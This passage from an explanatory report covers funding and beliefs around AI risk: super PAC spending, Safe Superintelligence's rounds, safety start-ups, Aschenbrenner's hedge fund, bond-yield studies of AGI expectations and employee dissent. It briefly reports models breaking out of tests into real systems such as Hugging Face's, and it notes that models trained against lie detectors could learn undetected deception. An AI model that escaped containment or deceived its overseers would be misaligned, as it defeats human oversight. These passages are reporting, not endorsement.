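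Its largest spending on a competitive seat in November was $5.2 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts spending by all AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 seats, and adds that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 state and local ballot measures. In the closest races, most Republicans supported by either network lost, but this is weak evidence about the networks' influence because Democrats won control of Congress that night. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, observes that the AI and cryptocurrency industries won safe races, but that most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics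 was clearly not working.

### Interests and beliefs

The spending made financial sense for Andreessen and Horowitz even if it was unlikely to succeed. Their firm manages roughly $90 billion, and venture partners typically keep at least a fifth of their funds' profits. At a fifth, a $50 million gift pays for itself if it adds $250 million to those profits, which is less than 0.3% of the money under management. An investor who had never heard of existential risk might have made the same gift to avoid rules on liability or data centres.

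The firm also opposes regulation of cryptocurrency, which nobody expects to cause extinction. Americans for Financial Reform, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, puts the firm's political spending this cycle at $115.5 million, including crypto, so well over half went to something other than Leading the Future. The firm seems to resist regulation wherever it invests. Andreessen's essays show that he thinks the danger from AI is imaginary, but he would have had reason to spend the money even if he thought it was real.

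Brockman's motives are harder to infer. In 2017 he and Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", and eight years later he and his wife gave $25 million to a network that targeted the legislator who wrote a safety law. He may have stopped worrying, or he may still worry but think that fifty sets of state rules would make the problem worse, or that his own company will handle AGI best if legislators leave it alone. The filings don't show which explanation is right, and each is compatible with owning a large stake in OpenAI.

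The donors to Public First have financial interests too. Anthropic's employees own shares in a company that markets itself as cautious, and $1 million means less to them now that those shares are so valuable. Gifts from people at rival companies are better evidence of belief. Transformer's *Public First* (2026) lists $250,000 from an employee of Google DeepMind and $5,000 from one at OpenAI, whose president was the other side's best-known donor from an AI company. Neither employee had an obvious commercial reason to give unless they owned shares in Anthropic, and the filings don't show whether they did.

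## Safe Superintelligence and the start-ups that sell safety

On 4 September 2024, a week after California's Assembly passed SB 1047, a new company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), announced that it had raised $1 billion. Its investors included Andreessen Horowitz, which was still fighting the bill. SSI had ten employees and no product. It planned to build a safe superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people. Start-ups that sell safety work to customers who need it now have raised far less.

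### How SSI raised its money

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after he had helped dismiss Sam Altman and then asked for him back. In June he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher, and Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple. On its website, the company promises "one goal and one product" and a business model that keeps safety and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

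| Date | Sum | Valuation | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global, SV Angel, NFDG |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Greenoaks, Andreessen Horowitz, DST Global, Lightspeed, Alphabet, Nvidia |
| July 2026 | Undisclosed, reportedly $5 billion | Undisclosed | Nvidia |

People close to the first deal put SSI's valuation at $5 billion, according to a Reuters report in Business Day (2024). Gross, then SSI's CEO, ran NFDG with the investor Nat Friedman, so he was on both sides of the sale. Axios' *Ilya Sutskever's AI startup raises more than $1 billion* (2024) noted that the investors paid entirely in cash. Cloud credits would have tied SSI to one cloud provider.

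The price then rose quickly. On 7 February 2025 Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion* described early talks with investors, and eleven days later Fortune (2025) reported a figure above $30 billion. SSI released nothing in between. Greenoaks, a San Francisco investment firm, led the round with $500 million, according to Computing's *Alphabet and Nvidia back Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence*. Meta tried to buy the company that year. Sutskever refused, Gross left for Meta, and Sutskever became CEO.

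In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) and SSI announced a "substantial investment" by NVIDIA in SSI without giving the sum. Verdict cites a Bloomberg report of $5 billion. Sutskever had said the previous November that SSI had raised $3 billion in total. *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), published by SiliconANGLE, cites a new total of more than $7 billion from the data company PitchBook, which roughly fits the Bloomberg figure. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, still gave SSI's 2025 valuation of $32 billion.

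By late August SSI had more than 50 employees, and one of its investors, Gavin Baker, expected its first language model within days, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). No launch had been reported by early December.

### Why Andreessen Horowitz invested

Andreessen's manifesto listed existential risk first among its enemies less than a year before Safe Superintelligence's first funding round. His firm still bought shares in the company, whose name implies that superintelligence could be unsafe, and bought more in 2025.

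Sutskever himself is the most likely reason investors backed Safe Superintelligence. He helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that started the current boom in neural networks, and then led research at OpenAI. Axios credited the first round to the founders' pedigree, and Reuters attributed investors' later interest to Sutskever's reputation and his promise of a new approach. Andreessen Horowitz also led a $2 billion round in 2025 for Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. The firm seems to have wanted shares in whatever companies OpenAI's departing leaders started.

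The investment could also be a hedge, since the firm already owned part of OpenAI and nobody could be sure which developer would win. But shares in SSI would not protect the firm if AI caused human extinction, because they would then be worthless, and a minority holding gives little power to prevent it. They might be a small hedge against strict safety laws, if a company with SSI's reputation found those laws easier to meet.

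The firm wanted shares in SSI because of Sutskever's record, and its indifference to the company's mission probably helped too. SSI says it will advance AI's abilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, an aim that an accelerationist could mostly accept. It is also an ordinary for-profit company, so its investors did not have to accept a cap on returns or a nonprofit board. An investor who thinks the danger is imaginary can regard the word "safe" as harmless.

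### What investors own while nothing is for sale

SSI has no profits from which to pay dividends, but later investors may value its shares more highly. If both valuations in the table include the new money, the first investors paid $1 billion for 20% of SSI. The second round diluted their stake to 18.75%, which was worth $6 billion at the new valuation of $32 billion. Even if SSI has sold no products, a venture fund can report such a gain to its own investors and use it to raise its next fund.

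Shareholders need a buyer to turn the gain into cash. Meta's approach suggested that they might find one even if the research failed, because a large company may pay a great deal just to hire the staff. But Gross's departure showed that Meta could hire people without paying the shareholders.

Investors also give up other returns while they wait. If they could earn 10% a year elsewhere, a $32 billion company would have to be worth about $52 billion after five years to match that return, and more if it keeps issuing shares that dilute their stake.

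SSI has no customers or sales, which shields it from commercial pressure, but only while its money lasts. A company without revenue has to raise money again every year or two, and Globes reports that some of SSI's investors are thought to be pressing for progress towards a product. No public commitment requires them to be patient, so SSI's promise depends mostly on Sutskever. He didn't copy OpenAI's special terms, perhaps because he had seen how little they helped its board in 2023.

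Sutskever's refusal to sell products is weak evidence that he believes in AI existential risk, because there is little sign that forgoing revenue lowered SSI's valuation. Murati's company, which did plan to sell products, was valued at $12 billion in 2025, much less than SSI.

### From a straight shot to "maybe"

SSI calls its plan a "straight shot", meaning that it would release no product except a superintelligence. In 2024 Gross wanted investors who would accept "a couple of years" of research first. In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether the straight shot was still the plan, and Sutskever answered "Maybe."

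Sutskever still saw an advantage in avoiding the market's "rat race", which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he thought superintelligence might take longer than he had expected. He had also come to think that people, including most AI researchers, can't imagine powerful AI until they see it, and he now cared more about releasing it "incrementally and in advance". Patel added that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mainly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release. He pictured a superintelligence as being like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old that would learn its jobs after its release.

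These are respectable reasons to change a plan, but they resemble the reasons OpenAI and Anthropic give for selling their models, and they would be convenient for a company under pressure to earn money. In its July 2026 announcement, SSI still described itself as a straight-shot company with one product.

It is much less clear how SSI would make a superintelligence safe. Sutskever told Patel that developers should aim for an AI that cares about all sentient life. He thought this might be easier than making it care only about people, because the AI would be sentient itself. Patel objected that AIs could eventually vastly outnumber people, so such a system might leave humans with little control. Sutskever conceded that this might not be the best goal. He thought limiting the power of the strongest systems would help, but wasn't sure how to do it. SSI has published no notable research, so outsiders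 can't check whether its safety work is ahead of its other work, as it promises.

### Nvidia's part

Patel told Sutskever that OpenAI was spending an estimated $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that rivals spread their computing power over many products, and that new ideas don't need the largest machines. AlexNet needed two graphics chips, and no experiment in the 2017 paper behind today's language models used more than 64. He thought SSI had enough computing power to show that its approach worked.

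Eight months later SSI announced that its research was "worth scaling" and that Nvidia's investment would increase its computing tenfold within a year. This is consistent with what Sutskever had told Patel, since proving an idea takes less computing than building the best system with it. Nvidia had looked at the secret research before investing and presumably found it promising.

But Nvidia also sells the chips. Suppose it invests $5 billion, SSI spends $4 billion of that on Nvidia's machines, and Nvidia keeps 70 cents of each dollar as gross profit. Nvidia gets $2.8 billion back, so it has paid a net $2.2 billion for $5 billion worth of shares. It evidently doesn't reserve such deals for companies that worry about extinction. It made a similar one with Thinking Machines Lab, combining an investment with a plan to supply at least a gigawatt of computing systems, and in 2025 it said it intended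 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI.

The deal makes SSI dependent on a single very large supplier for money and machines, much as OpenAI depended on Microsoft in 2023. This support has let SSI escape pressure from customers.

### Three companies with paying customers

Goodfire, founded in San Francisco in 2024, sells interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers look for patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts, then check what changes when they strengthen or suppress those patterns. The Japanese internet company Rakuten has used the method to detect personal information in customers' messages. Goodfire has also studied biological models, including one in which it looked for signs of Alzheimer's disease. In April 2025 Anthropic joined a $50 million funding round led by Menlo Ventures. In February 2026 the investment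 firm B Capital led a $150 million round that valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion.

The same tools might one day reveal that a model is deceiving its developers, which would bear directly on existential risk. Customers, though, mostly pay for help with privacy, false answers and science. Goodfire also uses what it finds inside models to train them, which some safety researchers dislike. A model trained against a lie detector could learn to lie without being detected, just as models learn to exploit flaws in a reward model.

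Irregular, an Israeli company formerly named Pattern Labs, tests how well AI models can hack. It builds simulated networks, lets a model attack them and measures how far it gets, much as the AI Security Institute did with Mythos Preview. Its customers include OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2025 it announced $80 million of funding led by Sequoia and Redpoint Ventures. Of the three companies, Irregular does the work most directly related to catastrophic risk, because developers use such tests to decide which precautions a model needs. It also has a conflict of interest common among auditors, because the companies whose models it tests pay it.

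The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells to businesses that offer AI agents and need to reassure their own customers. It wrote a standard for agents, arranges tests against it, and offers insurance whose terms depend on the results. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was an early customer. Friedman led AIUC's $15 million first round through NFDG in July 2025, ten months after that partnership backed SSI. One of AIUC's founders had worked at Anthropic and another at METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. The standard includes safeguards against helping with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but most insurance claims would involve ordinary business problems, such as leaked data or an agent that gives a buyer false information.

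Together the three companies announced $145 million of funding in 2025. SSI raised about fourteen times as much that year. At the rate Patel mentioned, OpenAI would have spent $145 million on experiments in about ten days. Tallinn estimated that building and training AI would cost about $1 trillion in 2026. Goodfire's $150 million is 0.015% of that. SSI says it pursues safety and frontier development together, so it is unclear which of the two its billions should be counted under.

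### Does profit point safety work in the wrong direction?

Supporters of for-profit safety work argue that customers can pay for research on the scale of the AI industry, which a few donors can't. Customers also complain when a tool doesn't work, while donors may never find out. Patel's point about aircraft and Linux supports this argument about complaints for faults that happen repeatedly and leave survivors.

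The objection is that customers pay to avoid harm to themselves, and an extinction would fall on everybody. Insurance shows the gap most clearly. Imagine an AI agent with a 1% chance each year of a mistake that costs its owner $10 million, and a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a catastrophe that costs the world $10 trillion. If a policy pays at most $50 million:

| | Average yearly cost to the world | Average yearly cost to the insurer |
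|---|---|---|
| Business mistake | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Catastrophe | $10 million | $50 |

The catastrophe is a hundred times as costly as the mistake, but the insurer has almost no financial reason to care about it. The insurer could offer a discount of up to $100,000 for preventing the mistake and $50 for preventing the catastrophe. A higher coverage limit would help a little, but no insurer has $10 trillion. Anthropic warns its investors about gaps in its insurance.

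The objection is weaker when one tool serves both purposes. If Goodfire learns to find the cause of a false answer, some of that knowledge may also help it find the cause of deception. Rules can also create demand that customers wouldn't create themselves. Irregular can sell tests for severe harm because frontier developers have published policies that call for such tests, and laws such as SB 53 require the largest developers to have these policies. This gives safety start-ups a financial interest in stricter rules, which would make them bootleggers in Andreessen's sense, even if they are sincere.

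A few small funds invest specifically in this kind of company. Juniper Ventures has backed Goodfire, and Halcyon combines a venture fund with a nonprofit that makes grants. Geoff Ralston, a former president of Y Combinator, started the Safe AI Fund in 2025. It offers start-ups $100,000 at a valuation of up to $10 million, or about 1% of the company. Fifty such investments would cost $5 million, and one company that reached Goodfire's valuation would return up to $12.5 million before dilution. Even a fund devoted to safety therefore has a financial reason to favour companies that could find a large market, and work that is useful only for reducing the risk of extinction may never have one.

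These funds have one clear advantage over Tallinn's investment in Anthropic, which he defended on the grounds that it displaced other investors' money. An investor in a safety start-up should hope to add money that nobody else would have supplied, because it then pays for work that would not otherwise be done. An investor can plausibly do this with a start-up's first $100,000, but much less plausibly in a round like Goodfire's in 2026, when ordinary venture firms were ready to invest.

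## The Situational Awareness fund and what markets say about AGI

Shares in SSI or Goodfire seldom change hands, so it can take years to find out whether their investors were right. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, invested on his belief in imminent AGI in the stock market, where results come faster. His fund has made billions of dollars in one week and lost billions in another. The same belief should also matter to owners of government bonds, because anyone who expected to be extremely rich or dead within a few years would have little reason to save.

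### From an essay to a hedge fund

Aschenbrenner had worked at FTX's charitable fund, leaving before the exchange collapsed, and then on an OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to The Decoder, he replied that he had shared a largely harmless document with three outside researchers and had earlier pointed out gaps in OpenAI's security.

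That June Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He got there by counting orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In his comparison, models had gone from the ability of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He credited three trends:

- Developers were using more computing power, by about half an order of magnitude a year.
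- Better algorithms were getting the same results from less computing, which was worth about another half.
- "Unhobbling" let models use abilities they already had, for example by giving them tools and time to reason.

Half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.2, so the first two trends together multiply effective computing power by ten a year, and by 10,000 over four years. Aschenbrenner expected a second jump as large as the first, which would produce a model able to do an AI researcher's job. Many copies of it could then make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less.

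Researchers can measure computing power and the efficiency of algorithms fairly well. It is harder to infer that a model with 10,000 times more effective computing could do a particular job, because no formula connects the two, and a model can pass a student's exams without being able to do a researcher's work.

Aschenbrenner also warned that AI companies guarded their secrets so badly that they were practically giving them to the Chinese government. If China stole the key methods, he argued, America would lose the lead that might let it slow down for safety at a critical moment. He expected the US government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. He thought the problem of controlling systems much smarter than people was unsolved but solvable, and he credited the "doomers" with foresight but called their proposals unworkable. In the essay, he presented danger mainly as a reason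 for America to build AGI first and in secret.

Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) picked out ten points from the essay within weeks of its publication. It warned readers about the essay's speculation but called it a useful synthesis of conversations among senior people in Silicon Valley. In September, Ivanka Trump, Donald Trump's daughter, recommended the essay on X.

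Axios was already describing Aschenbrenner as the founder of an investment firm focused on AGI. He had introduced the essay by complaining that "virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI", a claim that works both as a public warning and as a pitch to investors. His first backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, along with Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, whose partnership later invested in SSI. The trading firm Jane Street also invested. The fund, also called Situational Awareness, had reached $1.5 billion by October 2025, according to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025).

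The fund bought shares in companies that supply data centres with chips, memory, computing and electricity. It also sold software companies short, borrowing their shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) gives the fund's returns up to the summer of 2026, and Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* gives the latest quarter's return, taken from an investor letter.

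| Period | Reported return | Value of $1 invested at the start of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 67% | $1.67 |
| July–September 2025 | 33% | $2.22 |
| October–December 2025 | 56% | $3.46 |
| January–June 2026 | 439% | $18.68 |
| July–September 2026 | −65% | $6.54 |

Someone who invested in the spring of 2025 still had more than six times their money at the end of September 2026, while someone who invested at the end of June 2026 had lost 65% of theirs. The fund was much larger by June 2026, so the average dollar invested did far worse than the fund's overall return. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that Aschenbrenner was inviting investors to put in more money on the Friday before the collapse became public.

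### How the fund nearly failed

The fund had borrowed heavily, and Son (2026), in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, reported that its leverage had reached as much as 400%. At that level, a fund with $1 billion of its own money borrows $3 billion and holds $4 billion of shares. If the shares fall by 15%, the fund loses $600 million and holds $3.4 billion of shares, of which only $400 million is its own money. Its lenders then demand cash, which is known as a margin call. To get back to 400%, the fund has to sell $1.8 billion of shares while everyone can see the price falling. If the shares fell by 25% instead, the fund would lose all of its own money.

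Faber (2026), in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*, reported that the fund's largest holdings at the end of March were Nebius, Sandisk, Micron and CoreWeave. All four fell by more than 35% in July, while software shares that the fund had bet against rose. If the fund had been borrowing at the reported maximum against everything it owned, it would probably not have survived.

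On 30 July, news broke that Citadel, Ken Griffin's investment firm, had bought most of the portfolio. *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness's Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) reports that Citadel took only the shares financed with borrowed money and that Aschenbrenner's firm kept the rest. Several of the shares rose that day.

NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions* put the loss for July at about 67%. Reports of the fund's size just before the collapse range from $24 billion to $45 billion, so a 67% loss would be between $16 billion and $30 billion. The often-repeated figure of $35 billion is the difference between the $45 billion peak and the $10 billion that remained, and it probably counts some sold shares as losses.

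Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, told The Free Press that the lesson was "You never go full Kelly". The Kelly rule gives the size of bet that makes a gambler's money grow fastest in the long run. On an even-money bet that wins with probability *p*, that size is 2*p* − 1 of the gambler's money. If *p* is 60%, the stake is 20%, and the money grows by about 2% a bet. A gambler who wrongly thinks *p* is 80% will stake 60%, and the money will shrink by about 8% a bet, even though the odds are still favourable. A fund manager with a strong conviction about AGI can go broke in the same way, by overrating the odds of a bet while being right about its direction.

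### What the filings leave out

Other investors followed Aschenbrenner through his 13F filings, the reports that large US investment managers must submit to the securities regulator within 45 days of the end of each quarter. The filings list mainly shares traded on American exchanges, along with some options. They leave out short positions, private companies, most shares that trade only abroad, cash and debt. They show each option at the value of the shares it covers, which may be many times what the fund paid for the option.

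The filings left out nearly everything a follower would have needed to know in July, including the holding in the Korean chip maker SK Hynix, the bet against the software company Adobe, the stake in Anthropic and the loans.

The latest filing, from November 2026, shows the portfolio on 30 September. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* describes a substantial new collection of AI shares and options. The fund was up 88.5% after fees for the year to September. Klotter (2026), in *13F-Filing*, counted nine positions and mistakenly wrote that the fund had lost 92% of its value in 2026. That figure matches the fall in the total value of the listed holdings, much of which had gone to Citadel.

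After Anthropic's flotation, the fund had about 70% of its money in listed shares and 30% in private companies. The returns above exclude October, when AI shares fell again. Aschenbrenner has promised investors that he will take more care to avoid catastrophic losses, and told the *New Yorker* that "the market humbled us". His forecasts are as bold as before. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reports that he still backs Anthropic, where his wife is Amodei's chief of staff, and expects Nvidia to lose its protection from competitors.

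### Profit without AGI

A company that makes memory chips earns more when data centres buy more memory, and its profits that year are the same whether the data centres go on to produce AGI or only better chatbots. All of the fund's gains could therefore have come from a boom that ends without AGI. July's losses were not evidence against AGI either, since Zuckerman and colleagues attribute the fall in share prices to worries about heavy spending and the cost of borrowing. The arrival of AGI could even leave these shareholders poorer, if better algorithms let it run on far fewer chips.

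Aschenbrenner's forecasts are better evidence of his judgment than the fund's returns. Varun quotes the *New Yorker*'s list of those that came true, which includes spending on AI infrastructure that rivals the US defence budget, Chinese spying on AI companies, and trouble for traditional software firms. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds the essay more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where the government takeover of leading companies it predicted has not happened. Dubach also thinks research on deceptive behaviour by AI models has weakened the essay's case for optimism about safety.

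That optimism is the part most relevant to extinction, but the fund's trades don't depend on it. Fortune (2025) called belief in AGI one of the most powerful forces in the AI economy, and Aschenbrenner plainly believes in it, since he nearly lost his firm by acting on that belief. However, someone who thought AGI was perfectly safe would have bought the same chip makers.

### Interest rates as a forecast

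In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed looking at government bonds instead of AI shares. They argued that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if people expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill them.

A person can spend a dollar now or lend it for a year at a real interest rate *r*. An extra dollar is worth less to people who already have a lot. Economists often write its value at a level of consumption *c* as *c*^(−*θ*), where *θ* measures how much people dislike uneven consumption. If *θ* is 1, doubling consumption halves the value of an extra dollar.

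The loan pays back 1 + *r* dollars, but three things make each of them worth less than a dollar today. The lender is impatient (*ρ*), may be extinct by then (*δ*, the yearly chance of extinction), and will be richer if consumption grows at the rate *g*. Lending and spending are equally attractive when

(1 + *r*) × (1 − *ρ*) × (1 − *δ*) × (1 + *g*)^(−*θ*) = 1

If the left side were larger than 1, people would lend more and push *r* down. If it were smaller, they would borrow and push *r* up. For small numbers the equation is roughly

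*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *θg*

With *ρ* at 1% and *θ* at 1, it gives these rates:

| Expectation | *δ* | *g* | *r* | Price now of $100 in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 0% | 2% | 3% | $41 |
| Ordinary growth with a risk of extinction | 2% | 2% | 5% | $23 |
| AI boom | 0% | 10% | 11% | $4 |

If the 10–25% p(doom) attributed to Amodei referred only to extinction, and the risk were spread evenly over the next ten years, the annual risk *δ* would be about 1–2.8%. If most savers shared that view, real interest rates on ten-year loans would be one to three percentage points higher.

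Expecting AI to transform the economy and expecting it to end humanity both raise real interest rates, so a high rate would not show which outcome people expected. A low rate is evidence against both expectations. Chow and colleagues pointed out that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either neither kind of AI was likely to arrive in that time, or markets were badly wrong about it.

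### Bond yields when a new model comes out

Low rates in one year could have many causes, so later researchers looked at how rates changed when AI news came out. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) first covered releases from 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

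For each release date, they tracked the yields on US government bonds (the yearly return to someone who buys at the current price) from 15 trading days before the release to 15 after, and again from 30 before to 30 after. They did the same for inflation-protected bonds. To find out how often chance alone would produce such changes, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates.

Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. After a correction for the number of bonds tested, random dates gave a result at least as extreme about 4% of the time over the shorter period and 13% over the longer one. Andrews and Farboodi also used Metaculus, a forecasting website, to divide the releases. The median forecast date for general AI moved closer around 17 of them, and the fall in yields was concentrated around those dates. For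 those 17 releases, chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme 0.7% of the time over the shorter period and 4% over the longer one.

Investors in government bonds seem to react to AI, but in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues' equation predicts if progress makes a boom or a catastrophe more likely. With *θ* at 2, the equation implies that an average release lowered expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points, or lowered *δ* by 0.098 points. Here *δ* also includes the chance of an age of plenty in which money stops mattering.

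Both numbers are hard to believe. Thirty releases would together have cut *δ* by 2.9 percentage points. Since a probability can't go below zero, investors before ChatGPT would have had to put the yearly chance of extinction or paradise at 2.9% or more, and then lower it as better models came out. Andrews and Farboodi also find the size of the estimates surprising.

They also test whether changing fears of extinction could be the full explanation. An ordinary bond and an inflation-protected bond that mature on the same day would both be worthless after an extinction, so a change in the probability of extinction alone should not change the ratio of their prices. For long-term bonds, the ratio did change, so something else must be part of the explanation, perhaps lower expected inflation.

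### Other reasons for yields to fall

Economists have since proposed ways that good news about AI could lower interest rates. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero 2026) starts from the fact that rich households save a larger share of their wealth. If AI makes shareholders richer, they save more, and the extra savings push rates down.

Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University. In his model, AI enriches people who own shares, while those who rely on wages and safe bonds save because they may have less to spend in future. Growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero, whereas the simple equation gives 12% for the same growth. A year earlier, Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) argued that a race to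 own wealth before AI arrives could push rates up. Reasonable assumptions can therefore lead the same economist to predict higher or lower rates, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to infer a date for AGI from the bond market.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The equation treats growth as more of the same goods, which people value less the more they have. If AI brings new goods, such as treatments for currently incurable diseases, people have a reason to save for them.

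*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) makes the bond results even harder to interpret. Its sample adds open models and covers 47 releases, 24 closed and 23 open. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13–0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11–0.15 around open ones. The rise is less certain than the fall, and the effect across all releases is roughly zero. Björkegren did not find that the direction of the Metaculus forecasts made a consistent difference.

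One simple interpretation is that investors think open models make a boom or a catastrophe more likely and closed models make it less likely. Björkegren suggests a more ordinary possibility, that open models lead many more companies to borrow and invest. The effects of individual releases can also be hard to separate statistically, since OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss two days before GPT-5 in August 2025.

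Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, looked at spending instead. According to Andrews and Farboodi, they found that the big technology companies' investment in AI, combined with industry forecasts, implies high but very uncertain growth. The executives who order data centres may expect more from AI than buyers of government bonds do. Those buyers include pension funds and foreign central banks, which have to hold safe assets whatever they think about AGI.

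### Why believers might not move the price

A trader who expects extinction has no good way to profit from it, because no asset pays out afterwards. The trader can bet against 30-year bonds, and would do very well if everyone else came to agree in time. In the table above, the bond loses 44% of its value when *r* goes from 3% to 5%. But if the others don't change their minds before extinction, the trader pays the costs of the bet for years and never collects. In July 2026, lenders showed little patience even with a fund whose earlier forecasts had mostly come true.

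Borrowing to spend now avoids this problem because the borrower benefits immediately. Someone who sees a 2% yearly chance of extinction should consider a 3% loan a bargain, but the advantage is only about two percentage points a year. Few banks, moreover, will lend a large sum for 30 years for personal spending such as holidays.

There may also be too few believers to move interest rates noticeably. If people with 1% of the money in the bond market want 5% interest and everyone else accepts 3%, a simple average gives 3.02%, too small a difference to notice. Forecasts that do reach investors are often about something other than extinction. A scenario published in February 2026 by Citrini Research, an investment research firm, was about jobs. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) calls the scenario "famous but flawed". Halperin, one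 of the three people who proposed the interest-rate argument, also discussed there why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth were not yet visible in interest rates.

Low real rates are therefore decent evidence that most savers are not preparing for extinction or an enormous boom, but much weaker evidence that neither is coming. AI shares have been a better investment for believers than a bet against government bonds, because they paid off without other investors having to accept the whole theory. It is not publicly known whether Aschenbrenner has also made that bet, since his quarterly filings would not normally show it.

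## Jacob Coxon's resignation and dissent among engineers

After OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, he raised a fund to bet on rapid progress in AI. Jacob Coxon, another former OpenAI researcher, also expected rapid progress, but it led him to leave the industry. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Employees' testimony matters because they hear executives talk in private and see models the public hasn't seen. Most of them also own shares in their employers, which makes leaving expensive, and OpenAI employees once risked losing money by speaking out.

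### What OpenAI's critics won in 2024

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of the OpenAI safety team on which Aschenbrenner had worked. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its supply. Sutskever, the other leader, left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike then joined Anthropic.

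Days later the news site Vox revealed that people leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, had refused to sign, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The company then dropped the threat and released most former employees from the promise.

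In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees, 11 of the 13 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to:

- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- support open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets;
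- not punish anyone who makes confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had largely conceded the first request before the letter came out, and it answered the second by pointing to its anonymous hotline. California later wrote a weaker version of the second request into law with SB 53, which requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal channel to staff who work on catastrophic risk and bars them from punishing those staff for reporting serious dangers to the authorities. The last request is the hardest for a company to grant, because an employee could leak valuable secrets and sincerely believe the leak was justified.

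The signers wanted freedom to speak and didn't ask anyone to slow down, but by July 2026 employees were asking for more. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jack Clark of Anthropic counts about 1,337 employees of AI companies who then asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They included chief scientists, co-founders and Amodei, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

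### Why Coxon joined Anthropic, and why he left

Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton with a mathematics degree, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, and left after four months.

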